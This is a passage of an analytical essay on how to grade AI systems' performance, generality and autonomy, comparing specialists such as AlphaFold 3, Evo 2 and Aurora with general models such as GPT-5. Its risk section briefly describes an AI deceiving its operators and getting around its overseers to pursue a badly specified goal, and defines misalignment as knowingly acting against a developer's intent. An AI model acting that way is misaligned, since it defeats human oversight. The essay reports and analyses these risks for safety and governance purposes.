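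The harder problem with Aurora is deciding which system to grade. Results from the wave version can't be taken as evidence about the air-quality version, since the two differ in training and outputs. The original network does neither job until someone adapts it. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of AI weather models during the South Asian monsoon, treats this adaptability as what distinguishes foundation models from other AI weather models.

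Bodnar and colleagues describe Aurora as able to handle "any collection of Earth system variables at any desired resolution". If that is its scope, its tasks can't all be listed, and the Narrow column's "clearly scoped" set of tasks doesn't describe it. But they tested it on only four tasks, a small sample of what that claim covers. Aurora also needed preparation for new tasks, so it can't yet do others that would require as much. Waves don't exist on land or under sea ice, so the researchers had to extend the network to handle missing values. Good air-quality data went back only to 2017, so they added older, less accurate records.

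General training did seem to help. The version fine-tuned for air quality was better on every target than a copy trained from scratch, by 54% on average. Because the fine-tuned version had also been trained with more data and computing, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variety of the data. Some of it may be due to breadth, which the comparisons between chatbots and specialists couldn't show, and the result fits the idea that breadth is useful when data for the target task are scarce.

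DeepMind's 2026 hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, learns to predict global weather and individual storms at the same time. Alet and colleagues trained it on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and 10 megabytes of records of nearly 5,000 storms, and found that each kind of data improved its predictions of the other. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the leading global simulation. The researchers compared its wind strength forecasts with those of a different model, because the models that were best at predicting paths weren't best at predicting strength. They didn't compare it with Aurora, so their results don't show which of the two is better. WeatherNext Cyclones has a clearer scope than Aurora, since it doesn't predict air quality or waves, and one trained system produces all its outputs.

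### Where a finer scale puts them

The six grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* suit these models better than two columns do. AlphaFold 3 fits G.2, mastery of a closely related set of tasks, because all its tasks take molecules as input and output atom positions. Aurora's four versions together also fit G.2, since they all forecast physical conditions on a map. A single version might be G.1 if it does only one job.

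Evo 2 also seems to fit G.2, though less clearly. Judging a mutation and writing a genome are different jobs for a biologist, and one could argue that the second is creative, which would point towards G.3. But Evo 2 does both by calculating the probability of the next letter, and G.3 is meant for systems that handle domains as different as language and logic.

This puts all three models above AlphaGo, at G.1, and below ChatGPT-3.5, at G.3, an order the DeepMind grid can't show. But they share G.2 with a self-driving car and with AlphaZero's package of three board games, even though Evo 2 has a much broader scope than three board games. Missing human baselines are also still a problem, because the grade requires "mastery". AlphaFold 3 has mastery for most molecules if that means beating other programs. If it means being at least as good as the best experts, AlphaFold 3 doesn't have it for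 RNA, and nobody can check whether it does for sugars.

The finer scale also leaves unclear how to grade adapted models. Strictly, a system at G.1 can't transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. Aurora's wave version does one job, but it learned to do it by transferring what the original network had learned about the atmosphere. Whether the transfer counts depends on whether we grade the original network or the version a forecaster uses.

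### A middle column, separate grades or adapted versions

The smallest change to the grid would be a third column between Narrow and General, for systems that cover one field. AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 and Aurora would go there, and AlphaGo would stay in Narrow. Readers could see at a glance which systems span a field, though the column's limits would be open to argument because they depend on how a field is defined. AlphaFold 3, for example, covers most of molecular structure but only a small part of molecular biology.

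A middle column would still need one level for the whole field, and missing baselines cause the most trouble in setting that level. Suppose a field has ten tasks and people perform only three of them. A model that is Superhuman at two of those three and Competent at the third is Superhuman at 67% of the tasks people perform, but at only 20% of all ten. If we also award Level 5 for the seven tasks that nobody performs, the figure is 90%. With a cutoff of 80%, the model is Superhuman only under the last rule, although its test results haven't changed. The rule for missing baselines therefore matters more for rating such a model than whether it has its own column.

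Grading each task separately avoids that calculation. AlphaFold 3 would be Superhuman for single proteins, somewhere below that for RNA, and ungraded for sugars. A blank means that no human comparison exists, and evaluators can fill it with a ranking against other programs, labeled as such. Splitting one task into five would make the list longer without changing any other grade. The drawback is that the system no longer has a single place in the grid, but this seems acceptable for these models because the single place mostly hid information.

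The third option is to grade the adapted version of a model and leave the original network, or base model, without a level. This helps when people keep adapting the model to new tasks, which separate grades can't handle. For example, a version of Aurora tuned for cyclone paths has a clear scope and a set of test results, and it is the version a forecaster would use.

Adapting a model can greatly change how it ranks. Brixi and colleagues trained a small network to classify BRCA1 mutations from the numbers that Evo 2 computes internally for each sequence. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The base model had trailed other programs on ClinVar's single-letter changes in coding DNA. On the same kind of change in BRCA1, the new classifier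 scored 0.94 and beat them all. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, built another classifier on Evo 2 with researchers at the Mayo Clinic and reported 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants. The two scores come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure an improvement. Still, Evo 2's fourth place greatly understates what people can build with it.

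Grading only adapted versions also has this weakness, because it leaves out versions that someone could make next month. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training could undo their exclusion of viruses, so Evo 2's poor results on viruses may not apply to models built from it.

Combining the last two options would work best. Each adapted version would get a grade for each task it does. The base model's entry would list what people have adapted it to do and how much data, computing and redesign that took. Readers could then distinguish a task that took an afternoon of fine-tuning from one that took years of data and changes to the network. A developer also couldn't get credit for every task in a field just by calling the model adaptable.

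### A language model that calls AlphaFold

Adaptation changes the model itself, but a developer can also extend a system by connecting it to another one. Suppose a biologist asks a chatbot for the structure of a protein. The language model recognises the request, sends the protein's sequence to AlphaFold, and returns the predicted structure. To the biologist, the chatbot seems both general and superhuman at predicting protein structures.

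The grid can record this without contradiction. A general system's grade depends on most of its tasks, and AlphaFold improves only one. On a list of 1,000 tasks, it raises the share done at Level 5 by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The chatbot could also have a second entry as a Superhuman Narrow AI for protein structures, as the chatbots of 2023 did for short essays. The two entries together would not make the chatbot an artificial superintelligence, which would have to be superhuman at most tasks.

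Even the second entry needs a separate test, because the chatbot can fail where AlphaFold wouldn't. If it sends the wrong sequence or misreports the result one time in ten, at least a tenth of its answers are unreliable, no matter how accurate AlphaFold is. It would also have to include AlphaFold's confidence scores, which mark the parts of a predicted structure that are probably wrong.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, partly because its parts are hard to separate and developers often don't disclose how they work. They add that testing the model alone would give a poor idea of how the system performs when people use it, and that the human brain also has specialised, connected parts.

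They admit that if intelligence belongs to the whole system, how intelligent a model seems depends on its harness, the software that connects it to tools. They compare this to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent by getting a calculator. The comparison with the brain is also weaker for a tool like AlphaFold than for parts that developed together, because a developer can disconnect AlphaFold from one language model and connect it to another without changing either.

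Burnell and colleagues' rule gives people the same tools as the AI system, so the biologists in the comparison can run AlphaFold too. The test then compares how well the chatbot and the biologists use AlphaFold, and a chatbot that seemed superhuman could turn out to be only Competent. Without that rule, the chatbot may well beat all the biologists, but mostly because of AlphaFold.

"Built-in" also needs a definition. A tool that comes with the product clearly counts, but the case is less clear for a tool that the user adds or that the chatbot finds online and installs itself. If anything online counted as part of the system, every chatbot with internet access would include every public specialist, and its grade would depend more on what is available online than on the chatbot itself. A practical limit would be to count whatever the developer supplies by default and to name anything else in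 the entry, as in "chatbot with AlphaFold 3 added".

Adding a tool to a model can change its performance grade on a particular task, but is less likely to change its generality (G) grade. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* stresses that a model's overall profile can vary hugely with the tools around it, yet it gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and ChatGPT-3.5 without them the same generality grade, G.3. One more tool wouldn't change either grade, because neither model would then cover most domains of human thought.

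Researchers can sometimes measure how much each part of a combined system contributes. Brixi and colleagues did this when they designed DNA to be tightly packed in some places and open in others, a pattern that affects which genes a cell can use. Evo 2 alone can't design DNA to match such a pattern. The researchers used it to generate many 128-letter pieces, used two other models, Enformer and Borzoi, to predict how open each piece would be, and kept the best pieces before continuing. With 30 or more candidates at each step, the predicted pattern closely matched the intended one, with an AUROC of about 0.9. When they replaced Evo 2 with a source of random letters, the same amount of searching produced worse matches and less natural-looking DNA.

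The ability to design these patterns therefore came from the combination, and Evo 2 contributed a measurable part of it. Evaluators could test a chatbot that uses AlphaFold in the same way, by running the chatbot alone, AlphaFold alone and the two together on the same proteins. If the pair did no better than AlphaFold alone, AlphaFold would earn the superhuman grade, and the chatbot would deserve credit for making AlphaFold easier to use.

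## Capability profiles in place of a single cell

Separate grades suit AlphaFold 3 because its results are uneven, and a single cell in the grid hides this. General models have the same problem on a larger scale, since one grade has to cover thousands of tasks. A capability profile scores each ability separately, but someone must first choose which abilities to include. Morris and colleagues left that choice open, and two later groups proposed lists drawn from research on human thinking.

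### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its cognitive skills. Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of skills on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human abilities whose test scores tend to rise and fall together across many people. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. They adapted ten of its broad abilities for machines, leaving out physical ones such as motor skills, and made each worth up to 10 points, so a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

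| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's score of 57% means that the model earned 57 of the 100 points. It is not a percentile, because no sample of people took the tests alongside it. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand and publish an estimate. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but two graders may well disagree on a model's score.

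Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's "jagged". The model has full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. A tester might check this by asking it to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* lists image support, audio support, a larger context window and mathematics as GPT-5's main improvements over GPT-4. The largest gain in the domain scores was seven points, in on-the-spot reasoning.

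Each domain score also combines several results. In auditory processing, GPT-5 got all four points for transcribing speech, two of three for the quality of its voice, and none for judging whether invented words rhyme, following a rhythm or judging music. Its total of 6 out of 10 would lead someone who wants a transcript to underestimate it and someone who wants help tuning a guitar to overestimate it.

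Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can cover a model's weakness with one of its strengths. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of earlier work each time it answers, and one with unreliable recall can search the web. These workarounds are useful, but they take a lot of computation or fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A tester who sees only the final answers may wrongly conclude that the model has lasting memory.

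### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 list also has ten entries. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

The two lists overlap a good deal but treat some abilities differently. Metacognition, which the Levels of AGI grid requires of a general system, is one of Burnell and colleagues' faculties but has no domain of its own in Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Speed counts for a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total score, while Burnell's group would measure it separately across all tasks because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Dropping speed from the total would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%.

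The DeepMind protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results. Difficulty and format should vary.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages are its cognitive profile.

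Burnell and colleagues also want an estimate of uncertainty for each score. A model can give very different answers when it repeats a task, and a test meant to measure attention may partly measure something else.

The profiles Burnell and colleagues published are hypothetical. One system falls below the human median on some faculties, another beats the median on all ten, and the last beats everyone in the sample on all ten. When the paper appeared, tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition were still badly lacking, and the group was working with academics to build them. The method's advantage over the 57% score is that its second stage provides a distribution of human scores for comparison. Burnell and colleagues cite the work by Hendrycks and colleagues among existing efforts that, in their view, lack robust comparisons with people.

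### How to combine the scores

A profile is harder to compare than a single number, so people tend to average it. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores for their ten domains, which is equivalent to taking the arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 100 in one domain and 0 in the other nine, and a second scores 10 in all ten. Both have an arithmetic mean of 10. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 0 for the first system and 10 for the second.

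Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes a score that penalises unevenness. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p).

At p = 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p approaches −∞, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

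| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in one domain, 0 in nine | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 in all ten domains | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised from 0 to 30 | 60 | 54 | 49 | 30 |

GPT-5's coherence score is 24% and GPT-4's is 7%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than in the table of domains.) The last row of the table shows that raising memory storage from 0 to 30 would add only three points to the arithmetic mean but would lift the coherence score to about 54%.

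The score is also very sensitive to small changes near zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny value, and GPT-5's published geometric mean of 16 depends on the value chosen. Scoring 1% instead of 0 on memory storage would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39 and its coherence score to about 36%, a larger jump than the precision of any memory test can justify.

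Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which the strongest versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18%. GPT-5's 24% on the measure is closer to those scores than its arithmetic mean of 58% is. This is weak evidence because percentages from different tests have no common scale, and on an easier benchmark the arithmetic mean would have looked like the better match.

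Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the work. A model without lasting memory can prove a theorem in one session, but it would make a poor assistant for someone who expects it to learn their habits over a year. Fourati's penalty suits jobs that need every ability and is too harsh for other jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% on their own total but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile with the score.

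*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) scores each family of tasks separately and sets a minimum for each. A system reaches a level only if it passes the minimum in every family, and its score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. Adding a test can therefore lower a system's level but never raise it, so padding the list with easy tasks does not help. However, one badly designed test can hold back a good system.

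The DeepMind grid's "most tasks" rule is less strict than Chojecki's because it allows some failures. If GPT-5's ten domains are counted as ten tasks, the model passes five at a 50% pass mark and eight at a 40% pass mark. Under Chojecki's rule, it fails at either mark because of its memory storage score.

An average can also mislead people who use a model. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans are unreliable. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why people keep running into unexpected failures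 even as models' benchmark scores improve.

A model's average score on test tasks matches its average on users' tasks if testers sample tasks in the same proportions as users bring them. Even then, a user who knows which kinds of task a model does badly can avoid them, and may benefit from one that would be too risky to trust blindly. A profile of ten scores gives some of this information, but only very coarsely.

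### Where AlphaFold goes in a profile

AlphaFold would score 0% on the scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues, which doesn't measure the ability to predict protein structures. The closest ability it measures is science, worth two points under general knowledge, where a tester might ask which molecule is the final electron acceptor in cellular respiration. AlphaFold can't answer that. Connecting AlphaFold to GPT-5 wouldn't change GPT-5's score of 57%.

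A program that only transcribes speech could earn four points, an image and video generator up to three, and a pocket calculator arguably one, for fast arithmetic. Stockfish would get none for chess. The specialists at Level 5, the highest level in the DeepMind grid, could therefore score below a calculator, which the grid doesn't class as AI.

The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so the models that solved famous open problems in 2026 can't score higher than it did. A specialist system would therefore get no credit for superhuman performance, even if its subject is on the list.

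Of the ten faculties in the DeepMind framework, problem solving is the closest to what AlphaFold does, since it includes problems in particular domains. But measuring that faculty requires a variety of tasks, and one excellent result among many failures would raise the score very little. On the other nine faculties, AlphaFold would score at or near the bottom of the human sample.

A theory built from people's test results was likely to leave out protein folding. Researchers identify the broad abilities by studying how people differ on tests, and nobody tests people on predicting protein structures from sequences. The theory would likely leave out reading DNA and calculating a hurricane's path for the same reason.

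A natural defence of these schemes is that they were never meant to rank specialists. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure abilities that educated people commonly have, not specialised know-how or economic value. A score near zero for AlphaFold correctly reflects how little it resembles a human generalist. Aguilera Briones adds that psychologists settled the ten-domain structure before anyone applied it to AI, so a developer can't pass by choosing a favourable subset of tasks afterwards. However, people still had to choose the machine tests and the weights, and covering ten domains doesn't show that a system can cope with new conditions.

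I find no fault with the defence as far as it goes.

A low total score is misleading if readers take it as a measure of a system's usefulness. AlphaFold and a broken chatbot both score 0%, and only a separate record of results on protein structures would distinguish them.

### Grading the general models of 2026

The 57% score is for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures for a frontier model from their table.

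Newer models would almost certainly score higher. Todd expected GPT-5.4, running inside software that lets it act as an agent, to beat the 57%, especially on memory. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150.0 on its index of AI capabilities and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5. The index uses a different scale, so that rise can't be converted into points on the ten domains.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition of AGI or named a test for it, and that no test is generally accepted. Astra's published results, which the paper collects, are still uneven. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark,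 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on generality. The test places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is good evidence that it can learn new skills quickly, which the grid's General column requires, but the test doesn't measure whether it keeps them for months. The organisation behind the test warns that a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI.

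In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI. The standard for AGI was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. An AI as good as most experts performs at or above their median, so this judgement places the model just short of Competent AGI on the grid, counting only computer work. It is one experienced user's judgement and includes no percentiles.

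Shane Legg, who helped write the grid, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for a first stage before full AGI. In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, he gave Minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade. He described AI systems at the time as superhuman in language and knowledge but fragile in reasoning, continual learning and visual understanding.

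On this evidence, the best general models of late 2026 are near the border between Emerging and Competent AGI. One could reasonably call them Competent if only computer tasks count and "most" means more than half, but they would stay at Emerging if the standard were 90% of all cognitive tasks, including learning on the job. Their mathematical ability belongs at a far higher level, and a profile can show this without changing the ratings for their other abilities.

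### The continuum from AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, treats intelligence as a continuum and names three points on it. AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and the report equates it with the grid's Competent AGI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. Universal AI is the theoretical limit, which systems can approach as they improve but no computer can reach.

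Their bar for superintelligence is much higher than the grid's. A Level 5 general system has to beat every individual, while an ASI has to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It should also finish about ten times sooner. The 2010 limit matters because people allowed any tool might build an ASI and let it do the task. A system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would fall between AGI and ASI, where the grid has separate rows for Expert and Exceptional.

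The continuum is based on a measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It adds up a system's performance on all tasks that a computer could pose, giving more weight to simpler ones:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V.

Here V is the system's average performance on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves the task's weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it as inspiration rather than as a test.

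This measure is a weighted sum, so a strength can offset a weakness, as in the arithmetic mean. It still gives a specialist almost no credit, because describing protein structure prediction presumably takes at least thousands of bits, and even a weight of 2^(−1,000) is far too small to matter. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm may beat even universal AI on a particular set of benchmarks, but that universal AI eventually wins as the set of tasks broadens, provided both learn from the same data.

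The 2026 report mentions existing specialists only to rule them out as ASIs, because AlphaFold and AlphaGo are "superhuman in single domains". Its continuum has no separate place for them, whereas the grid has a column for such systems. The two DeepMind schemes also rate AlphaGo differently, as superhuman in the 2026 report but only Exceptional in the grid.

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Two systems at the same point on the continuum could therefore have very different strengths, which only their capability profiles would show. For example, one might be brilliant at mathematics but mediocre at planning, and the other the reverse.

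## Autonomy, and what a cell says about risk

Morris and colleagues write that the risks of narrow AI, even at the Superhuman level, likely stem more from human actions, such as accidental or malicious misuse, than from the systems themselves. They say the same of general systems below the Expert level. They expect job losses and economic disruption at Expert AGI, and think extreme risks, including threats to human survival, are most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and artificial superintelligence.

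They only outline the reasoning. Their example is an AI that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them to reach a badly specified goal. To do that, a system needs a goal that lasts beyond its next answer, some understanding of the people who oversee it, and the skills to get around them. A program that only turns amino acid sequences into structures has none of these. If it contributes to a disaster, somebody must have misused it, trusted it too much, or put it in charge of something.

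That much is convincing, but readers may also assume, though the paper doesn't say so, that harm requiring human involvement will be smaller.

### A dual-use specialist

A model that only predicts how changes to a virus affect its spread, and does so better than any virologist, would be a Superhuman Narrow AI. Vaccine developers could use it to prepare for new strains, and so could someone who wanted to start an outbreak. The harm would come from a human action, as Morris and colleagues expect, but it could still be enormous.

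The performance grade also measures the wrong thing for judging misuse risk. It compares the system with skilled people, but the risk depends on how much the system adds to what an attacker could do without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls tests of this difference "uplift studies" and lists them among its priorities for biological and chemical security. Stockfish is at Level 5 but would not help anyone carry out a biological or chemical attack. A virology model no better than the median specialist would be at Level 2, but it might help an untrained person a great deal.

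Some harms have no misuser at all. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk:

- In misuse, a user tells the system to do harm.
- In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.
- In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks come from many people, organisations or systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

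Shah and colleagues give an example of a mistake in which an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. A system like that could well be narrow. If putting the agent in charge counts as the human action to blame, then nearly every harm from narrow AI can be blamed on a human action, and the claim becomes almost empty. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes.

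### Exceptional AGI as a planning level

The same Google DeepMind paper shows how a safety team can use the grid. Shah and colleagues plan for general systems at Level 4, which they call "Exceptional AGI", and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. They chose Level 4 for illustration, and warn that severe risks don't begin at any single level, because different harms depend on different capabilities.

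They therefore don't wait for a model to reach Level 4 before guarding against misuse. They test whether it has specific dangerous capabilities, and if it does, they restrict access and tighten security. They use the level to decide how far ahead to plan, but handle each model according to its test results. This seems the right way to use a level, since a model can acquire one dangerous skill long before it is Exceptional at most things. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that the order in which a model acquires skills matters, because one that learned a lot of chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

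### Which cells unlock which kinds of autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on its own scale, separate from the grid of performance and generality, because a system's abilities don't determine how much people let it do. Each cell of the grid "unlocks" certain ways of working with AI, meaning that people could possibly, or would likely, adopt them successfully.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Possible with | Likely with | Example risks |
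|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | – | – | Existing risks only |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and automates small parts of it | Emerging Narrow AI | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Competent Narrow AI | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Emerging AGI | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Attachment to AI characters |
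| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human guides it or does parts of the task | Exceptional Narrow AI | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | – | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

People can always choose less autonomy than a system allows. For instance, a learner driver needs a car that doesn't drive itself. Narrow systems generally need a higher performance grade than general ones to support the same level of autonomy, because a general system may perform a particular task far above its overall grade.

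Morris and colleagues illustrate "AI as an Expert" with the use of AI for scientific discovery, such as protein folding, which they think is possible with an Exceptional Narrow system. The example fits poorly because an AI at the Expert level drives the work, while a biologist who runs AlphaFold chooses the protein, decides when to run the program and works out what to do with the answer. AlphaFold is therefore a consultant, however accurate it is. To lead a project, a system would have to choose the next experiment and notice when it needed help. Morris and colleagues say that Levels 3 to 5 may work well only with strong metacognitive abilities, which belong to the General column.

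The row for autonomy Level 5, "AI as an Agent", lists only general systems, yet Morris and colleagues would class a fully self-driving car as narrow, and such a car needs no driver. A narrow system can therefore have a great deal of autonomy if people are willing to hand over its one job completely.

### AlphaGo and a self-driving car

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* puts autonomy into a profile with three other dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5. One is generality, with its grades G.0 to G.5. The others work as follows:

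- Autonomy runs from A.0, for a system that acts only as its user dictates, to A.5, for one that does everything without oversight.
- Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, "mediated" ones where the system acts through people, and physical ones. Limited influence in a simulation is E.1, and comprehensive control in the physical world is E.5. A system that can only observe gets E.0.
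- Goal complexity runs from GC.0, for no goal, to GC.5, for a system that can generate its own goals without limit. At GC.4, a system has to balance and sequence many subgoals.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of AlphaGo and Waymo's car show how different two systems of low breadth can be.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | Waymo's car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3: chooses its moves alone, but people start and end games and fix faults | A.4: drives without human control, with remote monitoring and occasional help |
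| Efficacy | E.1: affects only the game | E.4: moves among people and other vehicles, often irreversibly |
| Goal complexity | GC.2: one goal, winning, through a long series of moves | GC.4: balances safety, speed and comfort while planning a route |
| Generality | G.1 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and the car are one grade apart in generality and three apart in efficacy. AlphaGo is much further above the average skilled human at its task, but its worst blunder loses a game, while the car's could kill someone. A regulator who knew only their cells in the DeepMind grid could not infer this difference in risk. With the profiles, the regulator could match oversight to each system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and an override.

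The profile doesn't capture every danger, however. By the same criteria, AlphaFold would probably be A.1, E.2 and GC.1, since it does one automated task and affects the world only through people who use its predictions. The virus model would get the same ratings. The efficacy rating reflects whether a system acts in a simulation or on a road, but not what its answers are about. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their efficacy ratings heuristics and say a fuller assessment needs sector-specific analysis, which the virus model would require.

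### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls a system strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold is strong in intelligence but not generality, self-driving cars are strong in autonomy but not generality, and GPT-4 is strong only in generality.

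Aguirre bases regulation on how many of the three properties are strong:

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, plus an off-switch nobody can remove |

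A further tier prohibits models that exceed a cap on computing power, until an international agreement lifts the cap. Aguirre would also make developers pay for any harm caused by systems strong in all three properties, even if the developers weren't at fault. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is safe and controllable. He hopes this would steer companies towards safer designs before detailed regulation is ready.

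Counting properties also leaves out the subject a system specialises in. The virus model is strong only in intelligence, so nobody would have to approve or even register it before training. Aguirre says in a note that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He is right, but the exception means that a regulator has to ask what a specialist system knows before treating it as less risky because it is narrow.

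### The case for building strong specialists

Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI", powerful systems that stay under human control, instead of systems strong in all three properties. He thinks people would lose surprisingly little. Nuclear physics already has physicists, for example, who could use better tools. It is also easier to predict what kinds of things a specialist system will do. Nobody can foresee a top chess program's moves, but it will only play chess. Aguirre accepts that some cures would take longer to arrive, and considers this a real drawback. But he argues that people may not get a second chance if they rush, and that if they wait, they can still build AGI later once they learn how to do it safely.

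Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, write that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to understand and verify. They also note that operating autonomously in the world takes a broad range of skills. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to the conditions under which they are built: a bounded task, defined data and measurable outputs. It recommends a narrow tool wherever one is viable, but predicts that agencies will often lack the data or money to build one.

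This safety argument differs from the one by Goldfeder and colleagues, who favour specialists because they expect them to perform better. The safety argument could hold even if general models performed better, as long as specialists were good enough for the work. Demand is a harder problem for it. Genewein and colleagues agree that a system could in theory be superhuman without being an agent, for instance by only answering questions, but they expect the most impactful systems to be autonomous agents.

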